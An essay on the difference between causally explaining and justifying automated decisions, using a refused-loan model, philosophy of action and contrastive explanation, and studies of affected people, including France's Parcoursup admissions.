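# Explaining how a model reached a decision and justifying the decision

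## A refused loan, a model and two different questions

Lenders, public agencies, hospitals and universities use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, a benefit, an organ or a place. When someone who is turned down asks why, the institution can give a causal explanation, which describes how the decision came about, or a justification, which gives the considerations that made the decision right or at least defensible. Explainable AI, the field that builds tools for showing how models reach their outputs, has worked mostly on causal explanation. Kolářová and Schmude (2026) criticise this focus in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, and are among several recent writers who think that people affected by a decision need justification too.

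In *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making*, Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues (2026) imagine a loan applicant who earns 900 euros a month, has a stable job and has recently defaulted (failed to repay a debt as agreed) twice. The lender's model estimates the chance of default on the new loan at 0.8, where 0 means no risk and 1 means certain default, and the lender refuses the loan. The example doesn't specify a cut-off for refusal, so this section assumes 0.6 for illustration.

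### How the model arrives at 0.8

A model of this kind is a formula with adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes facts about a person, called features, and produces a single number, the score. The features here are income, employment status, existing debt and credit history. Researchers who study the insides of neural networks use "feature" to mean a pattern of internal activity that represents something, but in the loan case it always means an input.

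The lender starts with training data, here the records of past borrowers and whether each repaid. A training procedure adjusts the model's weights until its scores for those borrowers match, as closely as possible, whether they repaid. If people with recent defaults often failed to repay again, the trained model will tend to give a higher score to the next person with recent defaults, so nobody at the bank has to write a rule that two defaults are a bad sign.

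In a very simple model the weights are there to read. Tajouri and colleagues give one in which the score equals −0.2 times income, −0.3 times credit history and +0.5 times recent defaults. (The inputs have to be on a common scale first, or an income of 900 would swamp everything else.) A higher income pulls the risk down and a default pushes it up, by the same rule for every applicant. A neural network may have millions of weights, and no single one of them gives the overall effect of income or of defaults on the score. For models like that, developers often turn to feature attribution, a family of methods that divide one output into contributions from the input features. How those methods compute their figures is a separate and contested matter, but for this applicant the result looks like this:

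0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8

The 0.4 is the average risk the model predicts across all the applicants in the data. (Tajouri and colleagues label it a "base approval score", which looks like a slip, since a higher number means a higher risk.) Low income adds 0.2, the two defaults add 0.3, and the stable job subtracts 0.1. These contributions depend on the applicant's file, while the model's weights are the same for everyone. An applicant with no defaults would get a different figure in place of the 0.3 from the same weights.

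### From a score to a refusal

The 0.8 is a prediction. If the model's scores match real frequencies, about eighty of every hundred people who score 0.8 will default. Tajouri and colleagues think calling such systems "decision tools" misuses language, because most of them produce a recommendation that somebody can follow or ignore. They define a decision as something that allocates resources and actually changes the state of things. The lender makes the decision, usually by comparing the score with a threshold, but it could also offer a different product or look at the file again when the applicant's income changes.

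The threshold is where the lender's values enter, and a little algebra shows how. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026), a paper on whether to offer a donated kidney in the usual order or route it out of sequence, derives the best cut-off from the relative cost of the two possible mistakes. The same derivation works for loans. Let p be the predicted probability of default. Refusing is a mistake only if the applicant would have repaid, so set the cost of that mistake at 1 and the expected cost of refusing is 1 − p. Lending is a mistake only if the applicant defaults. Call the cost of that β, and the expected cost of lending is βp. Refusing is the cheaper course whenever p is at least

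1 / (1 + β).

A threshold of 0.6 therefore corresponds to a β of two-thirds. This lender is rather generous, because it treats a bad loan as only two-thirds as serious as turning away a good borrower. A lender that considered a bad loan nine times as serious would refuse every applicant who scored 0.1 or above. A lender that considered turning away a good borrower more than four times as serious as a bad loan would approve this applicant, with the same model and the same score of 0.8.

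The calculation assumes that the scores really are probabilities. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) sets the same condition for inferring a threshold from the value of each kind of correct result. The calculation also takes the costs as given, so it can't determine whether the "1" covers only the lender's lost profit or also the refusal's effect on the applicant.

In practice, people often choose the threshold less carefully. *Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) traces the medical version of the result back to 1975 and finds that later practice has mostly not relied on it. A common recommendation is to switch treatments when the estimated probability passes one half, which, under the formula above, assumes that both mistakes are equally bad. The same paper quotes Kleinberg and colleagues, who in 2018 studied predictions of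 crime by defendants awaiting trial and judges' bail decisions. They complained that machine-learning work typically goes from data to prediction and stops there, and they thought it was at least as important to understand the step from prediction to decision.

The two are harder to separate in practice. In Germany, a company called SCHUFA calculates how likely people are to meet their payment commitments and passes the scores to lenders. SCHUFA does not refuse loans itself, but the Court of Justice of the European Union held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that producing such a score counts as an automated decision under EU data protection law when the lender "draws strongly" on it. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the Court relied on the German court's description of lenders' behaviour, in which a poor score almost always led to refusal. A score can therefore be a decision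 in law, but the lender has still chosen to follow it, and that choice can be good or bad.

### What the sum leaves unanswered

Assuming the attribution figures are accurate, 0.4 + 0.2 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.8 completely answers an applicant who asks which inputs raised or lowered the score. It also shows that the defaults mattered most, though not how the model's internal computations gave them that effect. If the applicant is also told that the lender refuses applications scoring above 0.6, they know how the refusal came about.

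Suppose the applicant asks why two defaults should be a reason to refuse anyone a loan. The sum doesn't answer that. Imagine a model that had picked up an accidental pattern in its training data and added 0.3 for applicants whose surnames begin with K. The sum for such an applicant would have the same form and would describe the model's decision just as accurately. Nearly everyone would still think the refusal indefensible, and their reason would have to come from outside the sum.

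In one of the dialogues that Tajouri and colleagues construct, a refused borrower replies that the defaults came from a short-term health problem and that every debt since then has been repaid on time. If illness is not among the model's inputs, the reply doesn't change the 0.3, and the causal account of the score is still correct. But the reply is plainly relevant to whether the lender ought to hold the defaults against this person.

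To answer the applicant's second challenge, the lender would need evidence and arguments that are not in the model's sum. It would need evidence that recent defaults predict trouble with repayment, which the training data may supply. It would also need to explain why that matters, for example because it is entitled to protect itself from losses or because lending to people who cannot repay harms them. And it would probably have to explain why it is acceptable to judge this applicant by how other people with similar files behaved. All of these points are open to dispute.

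People who are not experts can struggle to work out why a feature was considered relevant to a decision. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) describes employers who use consumer credit scores in hiring. They use the score as a proxy for trustworthiness because the two supposedly correlate. A rejected candidate who learns only that their credit score led to the rejection is unlikely to know what the score was a proxy for, or to see that it may be a poor one. Vredenburgh concludes that people need to know why a feature is considered relevant before they can contest a decision.

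Tajouri and colleagues give a sample explanation and a sample justification for a refused loan. In the explanation, they tell the applicant that current income is below the level needed to cover the monthly instalments safely. In the justification, they say that the refusal follows a credit policy meant to keep applicants from taking on risks they cannot bear, that the income threshold is based on statistical models and regulatory guidelines, and that applicants near the threshold can get other products or be reassessed once their income data change.

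Neither sample fits the 900-euro applicant very well. The sample explanation would be false in this case, because the lender has a cut-off for risk but none for income, and the defaults moved the score more than income did. The sample justification is at least the right kind of answer, because it gives purposes that a lender can try to defend. But it leaves out the defaults, which the applicant could fairly question the lender about.

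### Two definitions and an untidy vocabulary

A causal explanation is a true account of what produced an output or a decision, whether or not the decision was a good one. A justification gives the considerations that warrant a decision, judged by a standard outside the model. A decision is warranted when sufficient reasons support it. A reason, in this sense, is a consideration that actually counts in favour of the decision, not just something that moved somebody to make it.

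The definition of justification used here differs slightly from that of Tajouri and colleagues. For them, a justification offers reasons that the affected person can find reasonable, and it need not always refer to an external norm. Hénin and Le Métayer, whose work they discuss, require one, such as a law or an ethical principle. The stricter view is safer, as an example from Tajouri and colleagues helps to show. A company rejects job candidates who live outside an affluent neighbourhood and says that it hires locally to support the community. Many people might accept that reason even if the real purpose were to keep out poorer or more ethnically diverse applicants, so their acceptance doesn't show that the decision is justified.

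A causal explanation can also include norms, which makes it easy to confuse with a justification. If the bank's credit committee chose 0.6 because it believed that a regulator required it, the committee's attempt to comply is part of what led to the refusal and belongs in the causal explanation. Whether 0.6 does comply, and whether lenders ought to follow the rule, are questions of justification. Tajouri and colleagues similarly note that a justification may appeal to a norm that played no part in the system's design.

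Authors disagree on how to use the terms "explanation" and "justification". Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, distinguish explanation from justification, much as Tajouri and colleagues do. Vredenburgh uses "explanation" more broadly, to cover an agent's motives, the causes of an action and the reasons in favour of it. She calls the last of these normative explanation. Kolářová and Schmude likewise speak of descriptive explanations and "normative explanations or justifications". *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats explanation as a part of justification and calls the two together "reason-giving".

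*Accountability of AI Under the Law* (2017) is harder to classify because it says that an explanation for a decision generally means the reasons or justifications for it, but then tests whether an observer can tell how far a particular input determined the output. The sum for the refused applicant would largely meet that test. *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (Knoks and Slavkovik, 2026) reports that AI research as a whole has not agreed on definitions. It quotes a survey in which a justification "explains why a decision is a good one" and may or may not do so by explaining how the decision was made.

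Below, "causal explanation" and "justification" have the meanings defined above, and "explanation" alone has whatever sense the author or statute under discussion gives it. The choice of words has practical consequences. A lender that sent the refused applicant only the sum and the threshold would have explained the decision in Tajouri and colleagues' sense, but on Vredenburgh's account it would still owe the applicant the reasons for having that rule and for applying it here. *No right to an explanation* (Karlan and Kugelberg, 2025) distinguishes several things people might mean by a right to an explanation, then argues against most of them.

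## Causes, motives and justifying reasons

Babic and colleagues and Vredenburgh both borrow their distinctions from the philosophy of action. In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh divides explanations of an action into causal, intentional and normative ones. Her example of a causal explanation is that Aruna fails to collect her friend Myisha from the airport because she is ill. The illness is a physical cause, and the explanation doesn't need to mention anything Aruna thought or wanted. An intentional explanation gives motivating reasons, the considerations that the agent took to favour the action and acted on. An example would be that Aruna stayed at home because she thought Myisha would prefer a taxi. A normative explanation gives the considerations that really do count in favour of the action, even if the agent never thought of them.

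A single fact can be a cause, a motive and a justifying reason. Suppose Aruna realises that the illness is infectious and stays away to protect Myisha. The fact that it is infectious is then part of the cause of her absence, her motive for staying away, and a good reason to do so. Sandis (2021) gives a similar example in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?* His oversleeping can explain why he missed a lecture without being his reason for missing it, but it is a reason he acts on if he sees a doctor because he is constantly oversleeping.

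### What counts in favour of an act

In 1998, T. M. Scanlon described a normative reason as "a consideration that counts in favour of" acting in a certain way, a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016). A driver has a reason to turn the wheel to avoid a pedestrian, and a reviewer of Scanlon's work observes in The New York Review of Books that this reason exists whether or not the driver turns. Scanlon doubts that anyone can define the idea in simpler terms. In *Reasons, Evidence, and Explanations*, Brunero examines two attempts to do so, which treat reasons either as evidence of what a person ought to do or as explanations of why the person ought to do it. He concludes that neither has yet given enough grounds to reject Scanlon's doubts.

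A good reason for a decision can be outweighed by other reasons. If a joke is funny, that is a reason to tell it, but the embarrassment it will cause someone may be a stronger reason to keep quiet. A lender who shows that two defaults count in favour of refusing a loan hasn't shown that refusing is justified, because the applicant's stable job and record since the defaults may count for more.

A reason can also exist without anyone knowing about it. Parfit (1997) imagines failing to notice that a canal is frozen. He would have a reason not to jump, but it couldn't motivate him because he wouldn't know about it. The illness behind the borrower's defaults could be such a reason if it was never recorded in the lender's file.

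Jonathan Dancy, in *Practical Reality* (2000), warned against treating motivating and normative reasons as different types of thing. He thought that people use one notion of a reason to ask both what moved someone and whether it was a good reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce child obesity may be both a reason in its favour and the minister's reason for introducing it. Similarly, "the applicant defaulted twice" can answer both questions about a refused loan. This is probably one reason a letter that only lists the factors behind a refusal can look like a justification.

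### Having a reason and acting on it

When Donald Davidson published "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" in 1963, many philosophers thought that reasons couldn't cause anything. *Reasons, actions, and the will* gives him most of the credit for overturning that consensus. In the paper, which opens *Essays on Actions and Events* (Davidson, 2001), he says that anyone who acts for a reason has a favourable attitude towards actions of some kind and believes that their action is of that kind. He calls this attitude and belief together a primary reason. For example, a man who wants to turn on the light, and believes that flipping the switch will do it, flips the switch and unknowingly alerts a prowler. On Davidson's account, the man has performed one action that can be described in several ways, and his wish for light explains it only under some of those descriptions.

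Davidson's main argument is that a person can have a reason to do something and do it, but not for that reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone who sees two reasons to hoover early in the morning: there will be no time later, and the noise will annoy an inconsiderate neighbour. This person may act on only one of them. Davidson says the reason they acted on is the one they hoovered *because* of, and he takes the "because" to be causal.

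Davidson's opponents said that a reason explains an action by fitting it into a familiar pattern, as when a driver raises an arm to signal a turn. Davidson replied that the driver may have had a reason to signal but raised the arm because of something else.

A loan officer might reject an applicant who has two defaults on file and whose accent the officer dislikes. The bank can cite the defaults to justify the rejection even if the officer acted on the dislike. Identifying the officer's actual motive would require evidence about what caused the decision. On Davidson's view, an account of motives is therefore a kind of causal explanation, though Vredenburgh stays neutral on this point.

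Davidson also noticed that explaining an action by its motive always justifies it a little, in what he calls a "somewhat anaemic" sense, because it shows that the agent saw something, which may be very little, to be said for it. He gives the example of a man who has wanted all his life to drink a can of paint but never believes it would be worth doing. Gibbard (2003), in *Reasons to Reject Allowing*, mentions someone who takes up smoking because it will freak out her parents. We can report that as her reason without thinking it is any reason to smoke. Whether a prediction model has motives, even in this thin sense, is a separate dispute.

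Davidson treated motivating reasons as states of mind, a view that few philosophers now hold. Dancy objected that if this were true, people could never act for good reasons. For example, a good reason to run into a burning house is that a child is inside, and this fact about the house cannot be a belief or desire of the rescuer.

Shakespeare's Othello shows why the difference matters. He kills Desdemona because he wrongly believes she has been unfaithful. His motive is her supposed infidelity, but his *belief* in it is what explains the killing, and nothing justifies the killing. A lender makes a similar but less serious mistake when it refuses an applicant because it wrongly attributes another customer's defaults to them. If it writes "we refused you because you defaulted", it reports its motive accurately, but the statement is false.

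### The blood donor

Babic and colleagues use a different case to separate motives from justification. John thinks he may have caught a blood-borne disease. When the donation van visits his university, he gives blood for the first time, because he knows the service will test it and tell him if he is infected. He could get tested by his doctor, but he can't be bothered to go.

John's wish to know and his belief that donating will tell him explain what he did. Babic and colleagues call these good motivating reasons, since the plan would work. But a test at the doctor's would work just as well without putting other patients at risk, and John knows that. Babic and colleagues conclude that he lacks good normative reasons for donating and has most reason to see his doctor first.

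John's act is wrong because it puts other people at risk, whatever his motive. Suppose he has the same suspicion that he is ill but donates purely out of generosity. The patients who might receive his blood are in the same danger, and he still ought to get a test first. Now suppose he has no reason to think he is ill and donates only for the free check-up. His motive is as self-interested as before, but the donation seems fine.

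Motive and warrant can therefore combine in four ways. The table pairs cases from the philosophical literature with versions of a loan refusal. We assume for illustration that the sugar tax is good policy.

| Motive | Act | Philosophical case | Loan refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Warranted | The Chancellor taxes sugary drinks to reduce child obesity | An officer wants to spare an applicant unaffordable debt, and the loan is unaffordable |
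| Good | Unwarranted | A cook seasons a stew from a chili powder jar that in fact contains ricin, a poison | The officer has the same aim, but the file lists another person's debts |
| Bad | Warranted | The Chancellor introduces the same tax to benefit her husband's low-sugar drinks company | An officer who dislikes the applicant refuses a loan that really is unaffordable |
| Bad | Unwarranted | Othello kills Desdemona | An officer who dislikes the applicant refuses a loan that they could easily repay |

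Not everyone would fill in the second row this way. Judith Thomson imagined someone who comes home and flips a light switch, which by a freak coincidence causes a flash that badly burns a neighbour. Given all the facts, the person ought not to have flipped the switch. Many philosophers find that hard to accept because nobody could have foreseen the harm, and some hold that what a person ought to do depends only on the facts available to them. Others use both standards for different purposes. That seems sensible for the mixed-up file, because the officer may be blameless but the applicant still has a sound complaint about the refusal and needs the lender to correct it.

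The third row raises the question of whether a bad motive can make an otherwise acceptable act wrong. W. D. Ross wrote in 1930 that an agent's motives make no difference to whether an act is right. *Shoulds and Shouldn’ts* in the London Review of Books gives the example of sparing a man from torture, which is morally required even if one's aims are malicious. In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon distinguishes using a moral principle beforehand to guide an action from using it afterwards to assess how the agent decided. A selfish motive will often be a fault only in how the agent decided, though he leaves open whether intentions sometimes affect permissibility too. Barbara Herman disagrees with him. According to a Pomona College summary, she thinks that intentions are usually essential to whether an action is right and that people are obliged to have good motives. Courts have their own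 rules about when a decision-maker's real motive counts.

### Discovery and justification

The philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach drew a related contrast in 1938 between the context of discovery, in which a scientist arrives at an idea, and the context of justification, in which scientists assess it. The chemist August Kekulé said he thought of the ring structure of benzene while daydreaming about a snake seizing its own tail. The daydream may explain how he got the idea, but it is not evidence that benzene is a ring. A model's workings might similarly seem to belong to discovery, and the defence of its decisions to justification.

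Reichenbach's contrast between discovery and justification fits the model's predictions fairly well. A lender can check whether about 80% of people who score 0.8 default, without considering how training found the pattern. A successful check justifies the prediction, but refusing a loan also requires a defence of the threshold and of treating people according to such predictions, which the contrast wasn't designed to cover.

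The way an institution reaches a decision can be part of what makes the decision acceptable, whereas a hypothesis is true or false however anyone came to think of it. Babic and colleagues imagine a queue for kidneys in which fifty older white patients in poor health occupy the first fifty places and fifty younger, healthier Black patients occupy the rest. If a coin toss had settled the order, someone might defend it on the ground that the procedure was neutral. Babic and colleagues think that a lottery would ordinarily be the wrong way to allocate scarce organs but might be justifiable for distributing vaccines in an emergency. In either case, a justification has to discuss how the queue came about.

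### From a description to a verdict

Even so, no description of a process entails, by itself, that the result was warranted. Take the refused loan:

1. The model gave the applicant a score of 0.8, of which the two defaults contributed 0.3.
2. The lender refuses everyone who scores above 0.6.
3. The lender refused the applicant for that reason.

These three statements don't show that the refusal was warranted, since three statements of the same form could be true of the model that penalised surnames beginning with K. To justify the refusal, the lender needs another premise, such as "a risk of default above 0.6, estimated in this way, is sufficient reason to refuse a loan". That premise is a norm, and someone could reject it while accepting the whole description.

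This remains true even if the lender discloses all the model's weights, its training data and the minutes of the meeting that set the threshold. Condemning a decision also requires a norm, since "the model uses surnames" doesn't entail that the refusal was wrong without the premise that surnames ought not to matter.

The point goes back to David Hume, who complained in the eighteenth century that moral writers move from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining the step. Babic and colleagues argue against automating justification on the grounds that "we cannot derive values from facts". The facts used to train a model can't determine which ethical principle anyone should adopt. Scanlon similarly says that the standards of the normative domain itself determine normative truths, in a passage quoted in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Being Realistic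 About Reasons*.

Facts are still relevant to justification. Most philosophers think that normative reasons *are* facts, and the two defaults are as much a fact as the 0.3. But the description leaves out that the defaults are a reason to refuse, and a strong enough one to justify refusing.

Some philosophers try to derive "ought" from ordinary facts. On a simple desire-based theory, a fact is a reason for someone to act if it helps explain why the action would achieve something they want. A full description of John's wishes and circumstances would then entail that he had a reason to donate. But the theory that connects wanting to having a reason is the sort of premise in dispute, and having a reason to donate doesn't mean having a sufficient one. On this theory, a lender's wish for profit would give it a reason to refuse risky applicants, but the applicants could still ask why that reason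 should be sufficient.

#### Descriptions that already evaluate

One objection is that many ordinary descriptions aren't neutral. "The lender lied to her" describes what happened and implies that something was wrong with it. Davidson remarks that learning an agent's reason may lead us to redescribe an action as a lie or an insult, which can put it in an evaluative context. If causal explanations contain words like these, some of those explanations will support a verdict without any extra norm.

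The premise that the lender lied to her supports a conclusion about what the lender ought to have done only because the word "lied" already implies a norm. If we say instead that the lender told her something it believed to be false so that she would believe it, we still have to decide whether that was wrong. Some philosophers hold that the descriptive and normative parts of "lied" can't be fully separated. If they are right, the premise was never purely descriptive, and the argument about purely descriptive premises doesn't apply to it. Even the word "lied" doesn't always settle what someone ought to have done, for example when a person lies to protect a friend from a murderer.

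The objection has more force for human decisions than for the model's sum. "The officer refused her out of spite" is a causal explanation that also criticises the officer. The word "default" has a moral side too, because it means failing to pay what one owes, but people supply that evaluation when they read the label. In the training data, a default is just an entry in a column, and the model would compute the same 0.3 if the column had a meaningless name.

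#### Norms that everyone accepts

A more practical objection is that causal facts often settle the matter once people agree on a norm. If the lender and the applicant both accept that surnames must not affect credit scores, the discovery that K adds 0.3 settles whether the model is acceptable, even if nobody states the norm. The logical point still holds, since the norm is still a premise, but the applicant's difficulty in a case like this is getting the causal facts.

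However, agreement on a rule can be less stable than it looks. Babic and colleagues imagine a flu outbreak in which a hospital commits to treating the sickest patients first. Records of who was sickest and who got treatment seem enough to show whether it followed the rule. Then the staff learn that the hospital is four times as likely to refuse a Black patient as a white one. If the white patients are sicker, the rule may still justify the refusals. If the hospital's measure of sickness misses more cases among Black patients, that justification seems much weaker. The hospital needs causal evidence to find out which is true, and it may then have to reconsider a rule that everyone had accepted.

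A norm isn't right just because people agree on it. Babic and colleagues point out that slavery would still have been wrong even if a whole population had approved of it. A lender that cites a universally accepted credit policy has given the applicant a reason to expect the refusal, but may still owe them a defence of the policy.

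## What a person is asking with "why me?"

A lender can give a refused applicant a true but unhelpful answer to "why me?" if the applicant had a different question in mind. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen illustrates this problem in *The Scientific Image* (1980) with the question "Why did Adam eat the apple?" Someone who asks this may want to know why it was Adam who ate it, why he chose the apple over other fruit, or why he ate it instead of handing it back to Eve. "Because he was hungry" explains why he didn't hand it back, but not why he chose an apple.

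Van Fraassen uses the term "contrast class" for the alternatives the asker has in mind. People seldom state it, because the context usually makes it clear, but it can determine whether a question has an answer. Suppose a mother asks why her eldest son, out of all her sons, has paresis, a disease that can follow untreated syphilis. If he is the only one of them who had syphilis, that answers her question. But if someone asks why he has paresis when the other members of his country club don't, and they all had untreated syphilis too, his syphilis doesn't explain the difference.

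Peter Lipton, who defended a causal view of explanation in *Contrastive Explanation* (1990), argues in *Making a Difference* that to explain why one thing happened rather than another, we usually have to cite a cause that has no counterpart in the other case. For example, a drought may explain why India has a famine this year and had none in other years. It won't explain why India has a famine when another country with the same drought doesn't, but the Indian government's failure to store enough food might.

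What explains the refusal also depends on whom the refused applicant, who had two defaults and scored 0.8, is compared with. Suppose the lender approved a neighbour with the same income and a similar job but no defaults, who scored 0.45. The defaults explain why the two got different results. Suppose it also approved a colleague who has two defaults but earns far more. The defaults can't explain why the colleague was approved and the applicant wasn't, even though they still add 0.3 to the applicant's score. If the lender approved someone with an identical file, none of the inputs explains the different results, and the applicant should probably ask whether an employee overrode the cut-off.

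Feature attribution adds each feature's contribution to the average score of 0.4, so it explains why this applicant scored 0.8 rather than 0.4. The applicant probably cares more about why the lender said no rather than yes, which depends on the cut-off of 0.6.

Lipton also suggests that when we compare two people, we are often interested in only one of them. We ask why Smith rather than Jones has paresis to find out what would have been different about Smith if he had stayed healthy. An applicant who mentions the neighbour may likewise just want to know what was wrong with their own file. But they may suspect that the lender treats people like the neighbour better, in which case they are asking about both applicants.

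### The kind of answer wanted

Even when the contrast is clear, people can want different kinds of answer. In another of van Fraassen's examples, a father asks his teenage son why the porch light is on, and the son replies that the switch is closed and electricity is reaching the bulb. The father will probably find this impudent, because he wanted to hear something like "we're expecting company". If they were rewiring the house and the father feared a short circuit, the son's answer would be just right.

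Van Fraassen also borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson about explaining a death on the road. The doctor cites a haemorrhage, the barrister the driver's negligence, the carriage-builder a defective brake and the town planner the tall shrubbery at the turning. Each treats as fixed something that another would change. A lender that tells the applicant the defaults led to the refusal treats its own cut-off as fixed. It would be equally true to say that the applicant would have got the loan if the cut-off had been 0.85.

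Van Fraassen's theory is only about explanation, so it doesn't cover an applicant who wants the lender to justify the cut-off.

### Six questions from one applicant

The table lists six things the applicant could mean by "why me?" The sample answers are invented and show what an honest lender with the information could say.

| What the applicant wants to know | Information needed | Sample answer |
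|---|---|---|
| Which facts about me moved the score? | The contribution of each input | "Your defaults added 0.3 and your low income 0.2. Your stable job took off 0.1." |
| Why did you refuse me and approve my neighbour? | The differences between the two files, and in how staff handled them | "Your neighbour has a similar job and income but no recent defaults, and scored 0.45." |
| Is it true that I would default? | Evidence about the applicant's own finances, and about how accurate the scores are | "We can't be sure. About eighty in a hundred people with your score default, and we don't know what caused your missed payments." |
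| Why should defaults count at all? | Evidence that they predict trouble, and an argument that it is fair to use them | "Borrowers with recent defaults fail to repay us much more often, and we think it fair to consider how people handled earlier debts." |
| Why do you judge people with this model? | A comparison with other ways of deciding, and a defence of the lender's aims | "Its predictions have been more accurate than our loan officers', which lets us charge lower interest." |
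| What can I change? | The changes that would bring the score below the cut-off, and whether the applicant can make them | "If you have no defaults over the next year, your score should fall to about 0.45, and we would approve the same loan." |

A causal account of the model and the lender's procedures can show the applicant which facts affected the score, how the neighbour's case differed and which changes would help. Explaining why defaults count and why the lender uses the model requires a justification. There is a further dispute about whether the merits of a general policy can satisfy one individual. Whether the applicant would default is a question about the applicant's future, which even a complete account of the model wouldn't settle.

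People easily confuse asking why the system denied them credit with asking why they are not creditworthy. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) draw this distinction in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* and think that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble with it. A model can predict well using proxies that tend to accompany repayment problems without causing them, but the person who receives the explanation may expect to learn what causes the problems.

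The applicant's two defaults raised the score, but if a short illness caused them and the applicant has since recovered, they may be a poor guide to whether this person would repay. The question "why am I not creditworthy?" also assumes that the applicant isn't, and a score of 0.8 doesn't establish that, since about 20% of people with that score would repay. An applicant who says "but I would have paid you back" is rejecting that assumption, and the lender can't answer by describing the model in more detail.

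#### Changing the next decision or this one

"What can I change?" is itself ambiguous. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, distinguish recourse, which means getting a better decision in future, from contestability, which means having a past decision revoked. For recourse, developers mostly use counterfactual explanations, which describe how the output would change if some of the inputs were different. In an example from Tajouri and colleagues, a lender tells an applicant that earning another 100 euros a month would secure the loan. They consider this more helpful than saying that the applicant's income is below a threshold, because it gives the applicant something achievable to do.

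Advice like this is of limited use to an applicant who thinks the refusal was a mistake. If the file contains another person's defaults, being told to earn 100 euros more won't reveal that. Huang and Grote conclude that counterfactual explanations are an inefficient way to detect errors in data or computation. They suggest letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals on the model. An applicant who already suspects an error could then remove a disputed default and see whether the result changes.

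The lender can also choose which counterfactual to disclose. Martens and colleagues imagine a lender telling a woman that it would have approved her with a higher income, ten more years in her job and a much smaller loan. The lender withholds the fact that it would also have approved her if she had been a man. The explanation is true and might help her plan, but it hides her best ground for a complaint.

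### What affected people ask

Kolářová and Schmude argue that affected people mainly want a justification, as the father did about the porch light. A classic psychology experiment showed that people readily see intentions even in moving geometric shapes. People also tend to see a decision system as carrying out the intentions of the institution behind it, so they ask whether an outcome was right as well as how the system produced it. Kolářová and Schmude also cite Vredenburgh's observation that people rarely care about the exact thought process behind a human decision and want to know whether the decision can be defended.

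Their evidence for this is mostly indirect. They cite a project by Lee and colleagues (2019) in which people affected by an algorithm for distributing donated food helped decide how much weight it gave to factors such as income and travel time. Participants became more willing to accept decisions that sent food elsewhere. Kolářová and Schmude attribute this to transparency about the system's values, but the participants also helped choose those values, which could explain the result just as well.

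An earlier interview study led by Schmude, *Information That Matters* (Schmude, Koesten and colleagues, 2024), directly recorded the questions of 24 people with little or no experience of AI. Half considered a system that was designed to predict Austrian job-seekers' chances of employment but never went into use. The others considered a wristband that detects falls among older people. Each participant had half an hour to question a researcher before a vote on whether to adopt the system, and all but one voted.

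The participants asked 187 questions about technical matters such as inputs, outputs and errors, more than about anything else. Many of these questions came up only in the second fifteen minutes, after the researchers had handed out a list of questions collected from AI developers and designers, so the total may be weaker evidence against Kolářová and Schmude than it seems. Questions about the inputs mostly came earlier. People wanted to know which features the employment system considered, how much each one counted, and why a feature was there at all, which is partly a request for justification.

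Participants asked 18 questions about the intention behind a system, mostly about the employment system, and nine about whether using a system was right. A job counsellor asked, "What is the benefit for society?" Another asked whether it was really possible to sort every human being scientifically using a few variables. A job-seeker who expected to be analysed wanted to see the results and asked whether there was a right of appeal. One participant asked the researcher, "Would you have said yes to this system?" Only six questions were about how a system would handle a particular case, though several participants wanted to know how the algorithm would treat their own case.

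Schmude and colleagues also found that people who thought a system was risky asked about the intentions behind it, while those who saw little risk asked how it worked. People often asked practical questions about the wristband, such as whether they could shower with it on. These findings suggest that people ask for more justification when a system seems threatening, and a credit model probably seems threatening to someone it has just helped to turn down.

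However, nobody in the study was contesting a decision about themselves. A person voting on whether to adopt a system has an obvious reason to ask about its purpose, and half of the twelve people who considered the employment system were counsellors. Kolářová and Schmude acknowledge that existing collections of people's questions, including this one, don't focus on the difference between requests for description and justification, and they leave that to future research.

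Kolářová and Schmude define a justification as a description of the norms and values that guide a system's deployment. Another difficulty is that an employment agency could describe its values accurately without showing that they are good or that the system respects them. Kolářová and Schmude partly anticipate this. One of their sample justifications lists the principles the agency said it had followed, and they suggest adding a second sheet on whether the system meets those principles in practice.

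### French university admissions

People who have been turned down are better evidence, and Tajouri and colleagues discuss a large group of them. Since 2018, school-leavers in France have applied to university through a national platform called Parcoursup. Under the previous system, oversubscribed courses often drew lots between equally good candidates. France's highest administrative court found that this practice had no legal basis. Tajouri and colleagues describe Parcoursup as a matching system based on the Gale–Shapley algorithm, which pairs applicants with courses so that no applicant and course would both prefer each other to their assigned match. The universities assess the candidates themselves, some by hand and some with local algorithms, and their criteria vary even between departments.

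Regional education authorities received 23,000 appeals in 2018, 25,000 in 2019 and 23,400 in 2023. Applicants can also write to the head of a course or the president of a university, and a single department may get 500 to 1,000 such requests a year. Staff don't have time to answer each one individually, so universities sometimes send standard replies prepared by their legal and academic departments.

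The platform's technical help concentrates on how the algorithm is designed. According to Tajouri and colleagues, some rejected applicants instead wanted advice, such as whether to include a particular course among their choices. Many wanted to speak to someone who ran a course that had rejected them, to understand why and to argue that they deserved a place. Tajouri and colleagues conclude that applicants usually want both an explanation and a justification. An account of the matching algorithm could provide little of either, because the applicants disputed the departments' assessments, which the algorithm takes as its starting point.

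The ministry could also say that Parcoursup complied with the law, but few of the rejected applicants were disputing that. They believed that a good student deserves a place on the course of their choice, and the system had disappointed them. That belief may be unreasonable when a course has too few places, and the head of one psychology department admitted that it might turn away very good candidates for that reason. A lack of places explains why the department had to reject somebody, but an applicant who asks "why me?" wants to know why it rejected them rather than someone else.

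The number of appeals doesn't show how many people wanted each kind of answer. People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical, because Tajouri and colleagues report that the sense of injustice is strongest among good students with highly educated parents. In a 2019 survey, 27% of students called the platform unfair.

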